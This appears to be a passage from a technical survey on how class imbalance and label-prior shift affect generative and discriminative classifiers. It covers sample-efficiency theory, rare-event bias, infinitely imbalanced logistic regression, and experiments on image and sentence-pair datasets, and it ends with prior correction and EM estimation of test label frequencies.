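Researchers can avoid losing the 1.1 points by weighting the training examples. They multiply the loss on each positive example by τ/s and on each negative example by (1 − τ)/(1 − s), so that the classes count in their population proportions. With unlimited data, this gives the same line as training on the right frequencies. King and Zeng, citing work by Xie and Manski from the late 1980s, say that weighting is slightly more robust than prior correction when the model is misspecified. When the model is correct, weighting uses the data a little less efficiently. Weighting also makes the usual standard errors badly biased. King and Zeng develop remedies and then prefer weighting in most cases where the population share is known.

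### How many examples each method needs

Even with the right prior and the right form, a classifier has to estimate its parameters from limited data. Efron (1975) compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis on Gaussian classes that share a covariance, where both converge to the best classifier. He found that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needs roughly one and a half to two times as many examples to get equally close to the best error rate. Discriminant analysis is more efficient because it uses the Gaussian shape of the inputs, which logistic regression ignores. Ruizvelasco (1991), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic-Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant-Analysis*, obtained the same ratio for hypothesis tests about the parameters and showed that it does not depend on the number of features.

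Naive Bayes makes a stronger assumption, that the features are independent within each class. If this is false, its error rate with unlimited data (its asymptotic error) can be higher than that of logistic regression. Ng and Jordan argued in 2001 that naive Bayes nevertheless needs far fewer examples to get close to its own asymptotic error. With d features, it needs a number proportional to log d, whereas logistic regression needs a number proportional to d. They therefore expected naive Bayes to be more accurate on small training sets and logistic regression to be more accurate on large ones, and they observed this on many small datasets.

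The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each feature separately. Suppose there are d yes-or-no features, and we want every estimated frequency within a class to be within 0.05 of its true value, with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, ln(40d)/0.005 examples of that class are enough. This is about 1,660 examples for 100 features and 2,580 for 10,000, so 100 times as many features require only 56% more data. Logistic regression chooses all its slopes jointly, and a small error in one can affect the others.

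These numbers are per class. A class that makes up half the data reaches 1,660 examples in a dataset of 3,320, but a class that makes up 1% reaches it only in a dataset of 166,000. Imbalance matters here because it leaves the rare class with few examples.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the result from two classes to any fixed number. They also dropped Ng and Jordan's unrealistic assumption that logistic regression directly minimises its number of errors, since in practice it minimises cross-entropy. They proved that a small excess in cross-entropy implies a small excess in error, and recovered the same rates, log d and d.

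Their theorems assume that every class has a frequency above some fixed minimum and that no feature is almost constant within a class. For any two classes, the information that distinguishes them must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the evidence from the features must not vary too much between inputs of the same class. For logistic regression, some linear classifier must come close to the lowest cross-entropy any classifier could reach. The training and test data must also come from the same distribution.

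Zheng and colleagues then tested the rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on features from seven pretrained vision networks, which they kept fixed, and drew five random samples for each training-set size. Naive Bayes approached its asymptotic error faster than logistic regression in all 14 combinations of network and dataset, but it was the better classifier on small samples in only about half of them, mostly with networks that had learned from labelled or captioned images.

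These results do not depend on a wrong prior. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, and the theorems assume that class frequencies are the same in training and test data. Unlike the error from a wrong implicit prior, the generative model's advantage also fades as data accumulate, and naive Bayes may end up less accurate than logistic regression. A generative classifier that does well on an imbalanced dataset could therefore be benefiting from either effect or both, and comparing accuracies on one dataset of one size cannot distinguish them.

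### A bias that resembles a wrong prior

Having few examples of a rare class also causes a systematic error that is easy to mistake for the effect of the prior. King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in finite samples, even when the sample has the population's class frequencies. For example, a sample might contain five examples of a rare class and thousands of a common class whose feature values tend to be lower. The lowest of the five values is almost certainly higher than the lowest the rare class can produce, so the sample gives little information about how far the rare class extends towards the common one. It gives much more about how far the common class extends towards the rare one. The fitted threshold therefore tends to be too high.

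For a model with one feature whose slope is known to be 1, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the average error in the intercept:

(π − 0.5) / [n π (1 − π)],

where n is the number of examples and π is the average probability of the rare event. When π is small, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of rare examples. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point with three datasets. He sees a problem with 20 events in 1,000 cases, thinks 200 in 10,000 may be acceptable, and has no worries about 2,000 in 100,000. Events make up 2% of each dataset. By King and Zeng's formula, the estimated odds are about 2.4% too low in the first dataset, 0.24% in the second and 0.02% in the third.

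An uncorrected prior causes a much larger error. In the example, where half the sample but only 1% of the population is positive, the odds are 99 times too high at every sample size. But the formula covers only a very simple model, and King and Zeng find that the finite-sample bias can matter in practice with several thousand observations.

Linear discriminant analysis, a generative model, has a similar bias. With one feature and unit variance, its threshold contains the log of the class ratio divided by the estimated distance between the means. King and Zeng note in a proof of their argument that when this distance is uncertain, the reciprocal of the estimate is on average larger than the reciprocal of the true distance. This moves the threshold further into the rare class.

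King and Zeng correct the slopes and intercept by estimating the bias and subtracting it. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* reports results by Leitgöb in which this correction goes somewhat too far in samples smaller than about 200, and recommends Firth's penalised logistic regression. Firth's penalty also shifts the prior. With a single yes-or-no feature, it is equivalent to adding half an example to each of the four combinations of feature and class. Half of the added examples are positive, so 20 events in 1,000 cases become 21 in 1,002, and the predicted probabilities of rare events are slightly too high on average.

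### One rare example against a hundred thousand

Holding the number of rare examples fixed while the common class grows without limit separates the two effects completely. Owen (2007) showed in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* that the intercept then falls without limit, like −log N for N common examples, but the slopes usually converge to finite values.

The reason lies in the equations that a fitted logistic regression satisfies. The predicted probabilities of the rare class must add up to the actual number of rare examples, and the same must hold when we multiply each probability by any feature of its example. When the rare class is very rare, the predicted probability is close to exp(α + βᵀx), and almost all of the total comes from common examples. Dividing one equation by the other gives

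x̄ = ∫ x exp(βᵀx) p(x|0) dx / ∫ exp(βᵀx) p(x|0) dx,

where x̄ is the average of the rare examples and class 0 is the common class. The factor exp(βᵀx) gives more weight to common examples that lie in the direction of the rare class, and β takes the value that moves their mean to x̄. The intercept has cancelled out. If the common class is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the solution is β = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀).

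Owen checked this with a standard Gaussian common class and a single rare example at x = 1, where the formula gives a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 1.57 with 10 common examples, 1.07 with 100 and 1.0003 with 100,000. The intercept fell from −3.19 to −12.01 over the same range.

The rare examples affect the slopes only through their average. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. He replaced all 608 active compounds with one artificial compound at their average. The six slopes changed by less than their standard errors, and the scores from the two models had a correlation of 0.9999. The intercept fell by 6.41, from −3.707 to −10.116. This drop equals the logarithm of 608, which is what the change in class frequencies alone would cause.

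The limiting slope of logistic regression depends on the rare examples only through their mean, which works well if they form one tight cluster. If half are at −2 and half at 4, the limiting slope is the same as if all were at 1, and the model will rank inputs near −2 as very unlikely to belong to the rare class. Prior correction can't help, because it changes only the intercept. Owen suggests dividing such a class into clusters and fitting one regression to each.

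The slopes do not always approach finite, nonzero values. When Owen gave the common class a Cauchy distribution, which produces many extreme values, the slope went to zero. In another case, the common class lay between 0 and 1 and the two rare-class points were at 0.5 and 2. The average of those two points, 1.25, is outside the common class's range, and the slope kept growing.

Where the limit exists, its precision depends on the number of rare examples, since x̄ is an average over them. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, derived the next term in the approximation, which is normally distributed with a variance that also depends on the rare examples only through their mean.

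With a Gaussian common class, linear discriminant analysis reaches the same slopes as logistic regression, because its pooled covariance approaches that of the common class. This is why the two methods agree in the first and last rows of the table of slopes above. Under extreme imbalance, then, choosing linear discriminant analysis over logistic regression does not improve the slopes.

### As many features as examples

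Owen's limit assumes a fixed number of features. Modern datasets often have more features than examples, and Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) study linear discriminant analysis for that case in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*. They let the number of features and the number of examples in each class grow together in fixed proportions. The classes are Gaussian with a common covariance, and the test data contain equal numbers of examples from each class. The classifier's threshold uses the class frequencies from training, so its prior is wrong whenever the training data are imbalanced.

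Cheng and colleagues ask whether one should throw away common examples to balance the training set. They fix the rare class and add examples to the other class, and find that the answer depends on γ₀, the number of features per rare example:

- When γ₀ is below 2, the error first falls slightly and then rises.
- Between 2 and a second threshold, the error first rises and then falls. The second threshold depends on the distance between the means and is 3.40 when they are three standard deviations apart.
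- Above the second threshold, the error falls, rises and falls again.

The error peaks when the total number of examples is close to the number of features. The estimated covariance is then nearly singular, and inverting it greatly amplifies small errors. With equal classes, the peak is at γ₀ = 2. Adding examples of the common class can move a dataset towards the peak or past it, which explains why the error rises and falls in the second and third cases.

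These curves reflect both the effect of the wrong prior and the benefit of more data. We can separate the two by removing the term for the training frequencies from the threshold in Cheng and colleagues' formulas. The table shows the results for class means three standard deviations apart, where the best possible error is 6.7%. The figures are approximate because they apply formulas for the large-sample limit to small samples.

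| Features | Rare and common training examples | Error with the training prior | Error with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 and 40 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 40 and 400 | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| 200 | 40 and 40 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 200 | 40 and 400 | 24.2% | 21.3% |

With 20 features, discarding 360 common examples appears to help, since the error falls from 13.5% to 10.9%. Keeping them and correcting the prior lowers the error further, to 7.8%, because the extra examples improve the estimate of the shared covariance. With 200 features, the extra examples reduce the error more than the wrong prior increases it, so discarding them would be a mistake even if the prior were left uncorrected.

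Cheng and colleagues also show that the error approaches 50% as the imbalance grows without limit, because the classifier eventually assigns everything to the common class. The prior alone causes this. With equal priors, 20 features and 40 rare examples, the error would approach 7.3%.

Even with the right prior, the classifier makes more errors on the rare class. In the last row of the table, where the priors are equal, it misses 33.1% of the rare class and 9.5% of the common class. It has estimated the rare class's mean from only 40 examples in 200 dimensions, and the errors in that estimate make new members of the class appear further from its mean than they are, so the classifier assigns too many of them to the common class. Moving the threshold until both classes have the same error rate would reduce the total error from 21.3% to 19.1%. A tuned threshold can therefore give a lower error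 than the one implied by the label frequencies, and an experimenter who tuned it on validation data would credit the prior with an improvement that partly comes from compensating for scarce data.

Cheng and colleagues regularise the unstable covariance estimate by adding a constant λ to its diagonal before inverting it, which keeps it away from singularity. The three patterns remain with λ = 0.0001 but disappear with λ = 1, where the error always falls at first and then rises as the common class grows. The error still rises eventually because the threshold includes the class frequencies from the training data, which regularising the covariance does not change.

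Cheng and colleagues compare the theory with small neural networks on two image tasks, telling handwritten 3s from 8s and horses from deer. In each task, they held one class fixed, at 500 digits or 1,000 animals, added examples to the other, and tested on equal numbers of both. The error fell at first and then rose, and imbalance gave some benefit at ratios of about 3 for the digits and 1.5 for the animals. They read this as the third pattern, since the networks have more parameters than training examples. But the third pattern also includes a final fall, and a fall followed by a rise fits the first pattern and the strongly regularised case equally well. The experiments do support the practical point that a moderately imbalanced training set can be better than a smaller balanced one, even without correcting the classifier's prior.

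## Controlled tests on images and sentence pairs

No formulas like those for Gaussian classes exist for neural networks trained on real images or text, so experimenters have to change the label frequencies and measure the effect. Argouarc'h and colleagues did this with small images in June 2024, in the same preprint as their theory of explicit and implicit priors. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, had already done so with pairs of sentences. In both experiments, severe imbalance usually lowered the generative model's accuracy less than that of a discriminative model without pretraining. But only the generative model had its own prior, which complicates the comparison.

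### Digits and clothing

MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains similar images of clothing. Each has ten classes. Argouarc'h and colleagues compressed the images by principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums of their values. They kept enough sums to preserve 95% of the variation between images.

The comparison used two models with similar numbers of parameters. The discriminative model was a network with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The generative model was a single normalizing flow that took the label as an extra input.

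To fit both, they used Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the parameters keep moving among values that fit the data. They combined this with Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing labels for the test images from the current model and drawing new parameters from the training data plus those provisional labels. They ran ten rounds of this under three conditions:

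- **Matched frequencies:** the training and test sets have the same label frequencies and the same size.
- **Mismatched frequencies:** the sets have the same size but quite different label frequencies.
- **Few labels:** the frequencies match, but the training set is much smaller than the test set.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

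| Condition | MNIST, discriminative | MNIST, generative | Fashion-MNIST, discriminative | Fashion-MNIST, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched frequencies | 96.3 ± 0.1 | 97.5 ± 1.5 | 87.7 ± 0.1 | 86.5 ± 0.9 |
| Mismatched frequencies | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 97.7 ± 2.1 | 70.0 ± 0.6 | 84.8 ± 1.7 |
| Few labels | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 96.9 ± 2.4 | 76.2 ± 0.1 | 83.7 ± 1.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the mismatch lowered the discriminative network's accuracy by 17.7 percentage points and the flow's by 1.7. The flow went from 1.2 points behind the network to 14.8 points ahead. On MNIST, the network's accuracy fell by only 1.1 points and the flow's hardly changed.

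The flow's results varied much more between runs. On MNIST with mismatched frequencies, their standard deviation was 2.1 points, so the best and worst runs were at least four points apart, and someone who trained each model once could have found the network ahead. The flow's average lead on MNIST grew by 1.3 points when the frequencies changed, with a standard error of about 0.8, which is weak evidence of any effect. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding change was 16.0 points with a standard error of about 0.6, which is far too large to come from variation between runs.

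Comparing the two models under one condition is safer than comparing one model across conditions. Some of the network's 17.7-point fall could reflect a harder test set, for example one with more shirts and fewer sandals. Both models classified the same images, so a harder test set cannot explain the network's 14.8-point deficit against the flow.

### Why the clothing results changed more

Argouarc'h and colleagues do not discuss the contrast between the two datasets, but class overlap would explain it. Shirts, pullovers and coats look alike in small grey images, whereas most handwritten digits are easy to tell apart.

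If an image is twice as probable under "shirt" as under "pullover", a discriminative classifier trained on five pullovers for every shirt will still label it "pullover", even when the test data contain more shirts. The same imbalance doesn't change the label of a digit that is 10,000 times as probable under "7" as under "1", because five 1s for every 7 still leave odds of 2,000 to 1 in favour of "7".

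The accuracies with matched frequencies fit this account. The network misclassified 12.3% of the clothing but only 3.7% of the digits, so many more clothing images probably lay near a boundary between classes. Making shirts rare and pullovers common should also lower accuracy more than making sandals rare and trousers common.

Scarce data could produce a similar contrast. Classes that are rare in training have fewer examples, and in the few-labels condition the network lost 11.5 points on Fashion-MNIST but only 2.8 on MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST loss was four times as large as the MNIST loss when labels were scarce, and 16 times as large when the class frequencies were wrong. The larger ratio would be expected if the prior caused much of the loss on Fashion-MNIST, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two conditions also differ in how many examples each class had.

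### What only the generative model received

The flow used the true label frequencies of the test set as its explicit prior. The network had only the implicit prior from its training data, which Argouarc'h and colleagues did not correct. For Gaussian classes, a discriminative classifier with a corrected prior matches a generative one exactly, so the lack of correction alone might account for a large part of the 14.8 points.

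The flow also learned from the test images by assigning each one a provisional label in every round of Gibbs sampling and then treating them as further training data. The network could not benefit from unlabelled images, because a model of p(y|x) does not model which images are likely to occur, so these images provide no information about its parameters. Argouarc'h and colleagues illustrated this with a simple linear regression, where a statistical test found no difference between the discriminative model's predictions with and without the unlabelled data (p = 0.566).

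In the few-labels condition, the training class frequencies match those of the test set, so knowing the test prior gives the flow no advantage. The flow still beat the network by 7.5 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 3.4 on MNIST, although with more labels it was 1.2 points behind on Fashion-MNIST. Unlabelled images may have caused much of this change. Some of it may also have occurred because generative classifiers often need fewer labelled examples, as in the comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression.

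The test images could also have helped in the mismatched condition, even though the two sets were the same size. Suppose each set has 10,000 images, and a class makes up 2% of the training set and 20% of the test set. The flow then has 200 labelled examples of that class and 2,000 unlabelled ones. If it labels most of the 2,000 correctly, it can learn far more about the class than the network can from the 200. The prior also affects this step, because a flow that used the training frequencies as its prior would assign too few test images to the class and then train on those wrong labels.

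The models also differed in architecture. A flow and a fully connected network may not be equally suited to compressed images, even with a similar number of parameters. On MNIST, the flow did better even with plenty of labels and the right class frequencies.

It is also uncertain how the experiment counted correct answers. The preprint's algorithm draws a label at random from the predicted probabilities instead of returning the most probable one. If the accuracies use these draws, a wrong prior lowers them even where the most probable label stays the same. In the two-Gaussian example with means at −1 and +1, reversing the nine-to-one frequencies would then lower accuracy by 37.7 points instead of 41.7, so the counting method probably matters much less than the differences in information.

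A few additional runs on the mismatched data would separate the causes.

| Additional run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The discriminative network with prior correction | how much of its deficit comes from the prior alone |
| The flow with the test prior but without learning from test images | how much the unlabelled images contribute |
| The flow with the training prior and without learning from test images | how much the test prior helps a generative model |
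| A discriminative network that also trains on its own confident guesses for the test images | whether only the flow can exploit unlabelled images in practice |
| Both models trained on equally common classes, each as small as the rarest one | how much scarce data costs when the prior is right |

If the corrected network reached about 85% on Fashion-MNIST, a better prior would be enough to explain the flow's lead. If it stayed near 70%, most of the lost accuracy would come from what the network had learned about the classes. Without these runs, the experiment shows that a generative classifier given the test prior and the test images can withstand a large change in label frequencies. It doesn't support the stronger claim by Argouarc'h and colleagues that discriminative models suffer from imbalance only because of the implicit prior.

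### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a classifier predicts how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise may imply the hypothesis (entailment) or contradict it. Ding and colleagues built a generative classifier for this task, GenNLI, which models the probability of the hypothesis given the premise and the label. One recurrent network encodes the premise, and another computes the probability of the hypothesis word by word. The second network can copy words from the premise, because the two sentences often share most of their words. GenNLI then chooses the label that makes the hypothesis most probable.

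This choice implies a uniform prior, which Ding and colleagues used throughout. They did not train on the test inputs, so unlabelled data can't explain their results. They created imbalance by reducing one class in the training data to 10%, 20% or 50% of its examples, and left the other classes and the evaluation data unchanged.

The experiments compared GenNLI with two discriminative models. InferSent is a recurrent network that, like GenNLI, starts from pretrained word vectors but otherwise learns only from the task's examples. RoBERTa is a much stronger language model pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The table shows median accuracy over five runs, first with the full training set and then with the named class cut to 10% of its examples. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, in RTE whether the premise implies the hypothesis, and in MNLI whether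 a pair shows entailment, contradiction or neither (neutral).

| Dataset and reduced class | InferSent | GenNLI | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, paraphrase | 73.1 → 49.2 | 72.9 → 70.2 | 87.1 → 74.1 |
| MRPC, non-paraphrase | 73.1 → 68.3 | 72.9 → 70.8 | 87.1 → 77.2 |
| RTE, entailment | 56.3 → 47.3 | 62.6 → 55.8 | 74.7 → 66.7 |
| RTE, non-entailment | 56.3 → 52.7 | 62.6 → 60.5 | 74.7 → 56.0 |
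| MNLI, entailment | 70.4 → 57.4 | 67.5 → 60.8 | 87.3 → 82.4 |
| MNLI, neutral | 70.4 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 61.7 | 87.3 → 83.0 |
| MNLI, contradiction | 70.4 → 60.8 | 67.5 → 61.0 | 87.3 → 82.7 |

With only 10% of the paraphrases kept in the training data, InferSent lost 23.9 points on MRPC and GenNLI lost 2.7. Paraphrases make up 66.5% of the evaluation pairs. If the full training set has the same mix, the cut reduces their share of the training data to about 17%, which is a large label-prior shift.

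Ding and colleagues also report the Matthews coefficient, which measures the correlation between predicted and true labels and is zero for a classifier that gives the same answer every time. Together with the accuracy and the class frequencies, it determines roughly how many pairs of each class a model recognised. After the cut, the MRPC figures work out as follows:

| Model | Paraphrases recognised | Non-paraphrases recognised |
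|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 27% | 94% |
| RoBERTa | 67% | 89% |
| GenNLI | 82% | 46% |

With the full training set, InferSent recognised about 83% of the paraphrases and 54% of the other pairs. After training on the imbalanced set, it answered "non-paraphrase" far too often, as a classifier with the wrong implicit prior would. Scarce data cannot be the main reason, because InferSent reached 58.1% accuracy after training on just 100 examples of each class. That is almost nine points higher than with the imbalanced set, which had about 270 paraphrases and many more non-paraphrases.

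On RTE, InferSent's accuracy was 47.3% with few entailment examples and 52.7% with few non-entailment examples. These figures add up to 100%, and the Matthews coefficients were 0.000 and 0.001, so the network must have predicted the common label almost every time.

GenNLI still favoured "paraphrase" on MRPC, although paraphrases had become rare in its training data. Neither the training frequencies nor a uniform prior can explain this bias. A likely source is the model of the hypothesis, since copying makes any hypothesis that resembles its premise more probable. The bias helped here because most evaluation pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "paraphrase" would give 66.5% accuracy, only 3.7 points less than GenNLI.

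### How reliable the small datasets are

MRPC and RTE had no public test labels, so Ding and colleagues reported results on the development sets, which they also used to choose between training settings. This makes the results too optimistic, and another of their experiments suggests that the effect may be large. They trained the models after flipping half of the labels at random, which, with two classes, leaves no information about the correct answers. As expected, RoBERTa had a Matthews coefficient of zero on MRPC, but GenNLI reached 0.214 and an accuracy of 68.5%. GenNLI can't have learned this from the training labels. A more plausible explanation is that they chose the settings that happened to do best on the evaluation data.

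Ding and colleagues also report two RTE figures that cannot both be correct. For RoBERTa trained with 10% of the entailment examples, they give an accuracy of 66.7% and a Matthews coefficient of 0.226. But 52.7% of the evaluation pairs are in one class, so that accuracy implies a coefficient of at least 0.33.

MNLI gives more reliable evidence because it has separate data for choosing settings and for testing. It also has about 130,000 training examples per class, so even a class reduced to 10% has 13,000. Ding and colleagues infer from this that data efficiency cannot be the only reason for GenNLI's advantage over InferSent. The inference is reasonable, but the advantage is small. When one class was reduced to 10%, GenNLI led by 3.4 points for entailment, 1.2 for neutral and 0.2 for contradiction. When one class was reduced to 50%, InferSent led for all three classes. The imbalance experiment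 also leaves out ESIM, the stronger of the two discriminative networks that Ding and colleagues trained without a pretrained language model. On the full MNLI training set, ESIM reached 76.7% and InferSent 70.4%.

### Why GenNLI also lost accuracy

GenNLI's accuracy on MNLI fell from 67.5% to 60.8% when its training set kept only 10% of the entailment examples. The imbalance itself must have harmed the model, because neither the stated prior nor a shortage of data explains the drop. The stated prior was uniform, which suits the roughly balanced MNLI test data. With the same method, GenNLI reached 62.8% after training on only 1,000 examples of each class, so discarding about 99% of the imbalanced training set would have improved its accuracy. The same is true of the training sets with few neutral or contradiction examples.

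The second stage of training may be responsible. For 20 passes through the data, GenNLI learns to make each hypothesis probable under its correct label, as a generative model should. For another 15 passes, it learns to make the hypothesis more probable under the correct label than under the wrong ones. With two labels, the loss in this second stage is

−log [p(x|y) / p(x|y′)],

where y is the correct label, y′ is the wrong one, and x stands for the hypothesis, with the premise given.

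Suppose 30% of the training examples at some input have label A and 70% have label B. The average loss is then 0.4 × log [p(x|A)/p(x|B)], which keeps falling as the model lowers p(x|A) relative to p(x|B). A sufficiently flexible model would therefore choose the more common training label at each input, as a discriminative classifier with the training prior does. The second stage can thus move the training frequencies into the nominal class-conditional likelihood, even though the separate prior stays uniform. This is an example of Bishop and Lasserre's point about tuning a generative model to maximise p(y|x).

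The effect may be stronger on some datasets than on others. GenNLI's predictions on MRPC did not move towards the common class, perhaps because fifteen passes through the 1,600 or so remaining MRPC examples involve far fewer training steps than fifteen passes through more than 270,000 MNLI examples.

Shared parameters could also be responsible. One network computes the probabilities under all labels, and only a few of its parameters are specific to one label. With fewer examples of a label, the network may learn to give that label's hypotheses lower probabilities, and so choose the label too seldom. Testing the imbalanced MNLI model after the first stage would help distinguish these explanations. Ding and colleagues report each stage's contribution only for the full training sets, where the second stage raised accuracy from 79.1% to 82.2% on SNLI, another inference dataset, and from 61.7%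 to 62.6% on RTE.

### Pretraining can matter more than the family

Like InferSent, RoBERTa learns the label frequencies of its training data, and its accuracy on MRPC fell 13 points when paraphrases became rare. But it had the highest accuracy in every imbalanced condition except one. On MNLI with few entailment examples, RoBERTa lost 4.9 points and GenNLI lost 6.7, and RoBERTa's accuracy was 21.6 points higher.

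Pretraining should help in two ways. RoBERTa needs fewer examples of a rare class because it already represents much of what the sentences mean. Better representations also separate the classes more clearly, leaving fewer pairs for which the prior determines the predicted label. The results are consistent with both effects, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

The exception was RTE with 10% of the non-entailment examples, where RoBERTa scored 56.0% and GenNLI 60.5%. RTE has only about 2,400 training pairs, so roughly 120 non-entailment examples remained. GenNLI also beat RoBERTa on a balanced RTE training set with 100 examples of each class, by 59.2% to 53.8%. A shortage of data is therefore enough to explain GenNLI's lead in the imbalanced test.

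RoBERTa did better in most of these tests on imbalanced text, even without a correction to its prior. But only the discriminative side had a pretrained language model, so the comparison doesn't show that discriminative models cope better with imbalance. A pretrained generative classifier would make the comparison fairer.

### A larger comparison without altered frequencies

A later and much larger study of text classifiers does not fill this gap. In *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of model on nine datasets, with three model sizes and seven training-set sizes. They trained all the models from scratch, which removes the effect of pretraining. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

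Some of the datasets are imbalanced, but Kasa, Gupta and colleagues did not alter the label frequencies, which are nearly the same in training and test data. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the largest class makes up 77.5% of the training set and 76.6% of the test set. A discriminative classifier's implicit prior therefore nearly matches the test frequencies. The study's main metric, weighted F1, is also a poor measure of performance on rare classes, because it weights each class's score by the size of the class. The smallest class makes up 5.5% of the test tweets, so if its score fell from 0.5 to zero, the overall score would fall by less than 0.03.

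The results mainly concern the amount of training data. In the largest models (12 layers), two of the generative methods beat the discriminative network on small training sets, but their advantage shrank as the sets grew. With a single layer, the discriminative network was best. On full training sets, the best large model was trained to fill in hidden words, including a hidden label.

The methods that Kasa, Gupta and colleagues group as generative treat the prior differently. Their autoregressive model predicts a text word by word from a given label, then chooses the label under which the text is most probable. This leaves out p(y), which amounts to a uniform prior, as in GenNLI. On the hate-speech data, the training frequencies would multiply the odds of the largest class over the smallest by about 13, but the autoregressive model doesn't use this information even though it is correct. The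 model that fills in hidden words and the text-diffusion model, which learns to restore masked text, both predict the label from the text, p(y|x). By the definitions used here, they should therefore absorb the training frequencies as a discriminative classifier does. Only the autoregressive model with the label placed first allows the prior to be replaced directly.

Other recent comparisons have changed the relation between inputs and labels instead. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) found that generative classifiers consistently outperformed discriminative ones on image and text benchmarks with such changes. A shortcut is a feature that is associated with a label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as a phrase that happens to occur mostly in positive reviews. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026)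 reported the opposite for text and tables when shortcuts were easy to find. Generative classifiers had competitive average accuracy but did substantially worse on the group with the lowest accuracy. When a shortcut stops working, p(x|y) changes, so adjusting p(y) cannot fix the classifier.

In one comparison, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used a discriminative network with about 17,000 parameters and a generative one with about 18,000, and kept the data, training algorithm and evaluation the same. Repeating that comparison with altered label frequencies, and giving both models the same test prior, would remove most of the confounds in the experiments on clothing and sentence pairs.

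## Replacing the prior after training

In the tests on clothing and sentence pairs, no discriminative network received the test label frequencies. Prior correction can account for them after training, using only the network's outputs and the label frequencies of the training and test data. The test frequencies are often unknown, and much of the research estimates them from unlabelled inputs.

### Deriving the correction

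Under label-prior shift, p(x|y) is the same in training and test data. Bayes' rule for the training data gives

p(x|y) = p_train(y|x) p_train(x) / p_train(y).

Substituting this into Bayes' rule for the test data gives

p_test(y|x) = p_train(y|x) × [p_test(y) / p_train(y)] × [p_train(x) / p_test(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. This leaves the classifier's output times the ratio of the two priors.

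For the two Gaussian classes with means −1 (left) and +1 (right), a classifier trained on nine left examples for every right one gives the right class a probability of 0.23 at x = 0.5. The table shows this probability corrected for two test priors.

| Test data, left to right | Left: output × ratio | Right: output × ratio | Corrected probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1, as in training | 0.768 × 1 | 0.232 × 1 | 0.23 |
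| 1:1 | 0.768 × 0.556 = 0.427 | 0.232 × 5 = 1.160 | 0.73 |
| 1:9 | 0.768 × 0.111 = 0.085 | 0.232 × 9 = 2.088 | 0.96 |

These are exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives with the true densities. For two classes, the calculation is equivalent to King and Zeng's intercept correction. A related method, logit adjustment, builds the ratio into the training loss.

Dividing the outputs by the training prior leaves numbers proportional to p(x|y), so a discriminative classifier with a known training prior can have an explicit prior too. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, uses this to separate what a network has learned from the conditions of its use. The likelihood ratio p(x|1)/p(x|0) depends on neither the class frequencies nor the costs of errors, which affect only the threshold for predicting class 1. If correct answers cost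 nothing, that threshold is

[p(0) / p(1)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

In the clinic with one neoplasia image per hundred normal ones, the likelihood ratio must exceed 100 to flag an image if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. An image twenty times as probable under neoplasia as under normal tissue falls below that threshold. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10 and the same image is flagged.

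### Estimating the new frequencies from outputs

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed the standard way to estimate an unknown test prior in 2002. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the quantity that depends on them. Šipka and colleagues write it as two repeated calculations:

1. Take the training frequencies as the first estimate of the test prior.
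2. Correct the classifier's output for every test input, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected outputs over the test inputs. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on equally common classes gives four test inputs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first class.

| Estimate at the start of the round | Corrected outputs | Average, the next estimate |
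|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 0.94, 0.88, 0.74, 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.82, 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.82 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.87, 0.66 | 0.86 |

The estimate keeps rising towards 1, which would mean that all four inputs belong to the first class, even the one with an output of 0.3. EM searches for the prior that makes the observed inputs most probable, which here is 1. But the inputs are only about twice as probable under a prior of 1 as under a prior of 0.5, so these four inputs are very weak evidence about the class frequencies.

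The method works when there are many inputs. In the two-Gaussian example with reversed frequencies, the right-hand class makes up 90% of the test data, and the estimate starts at 10%. Each round removes part of the bias towards the training prior. The first round gives 43%, the average prediction that Tasche's formula gave for this case, and the next three give 69%, 80% and 85%. The estimates converge to 90%.

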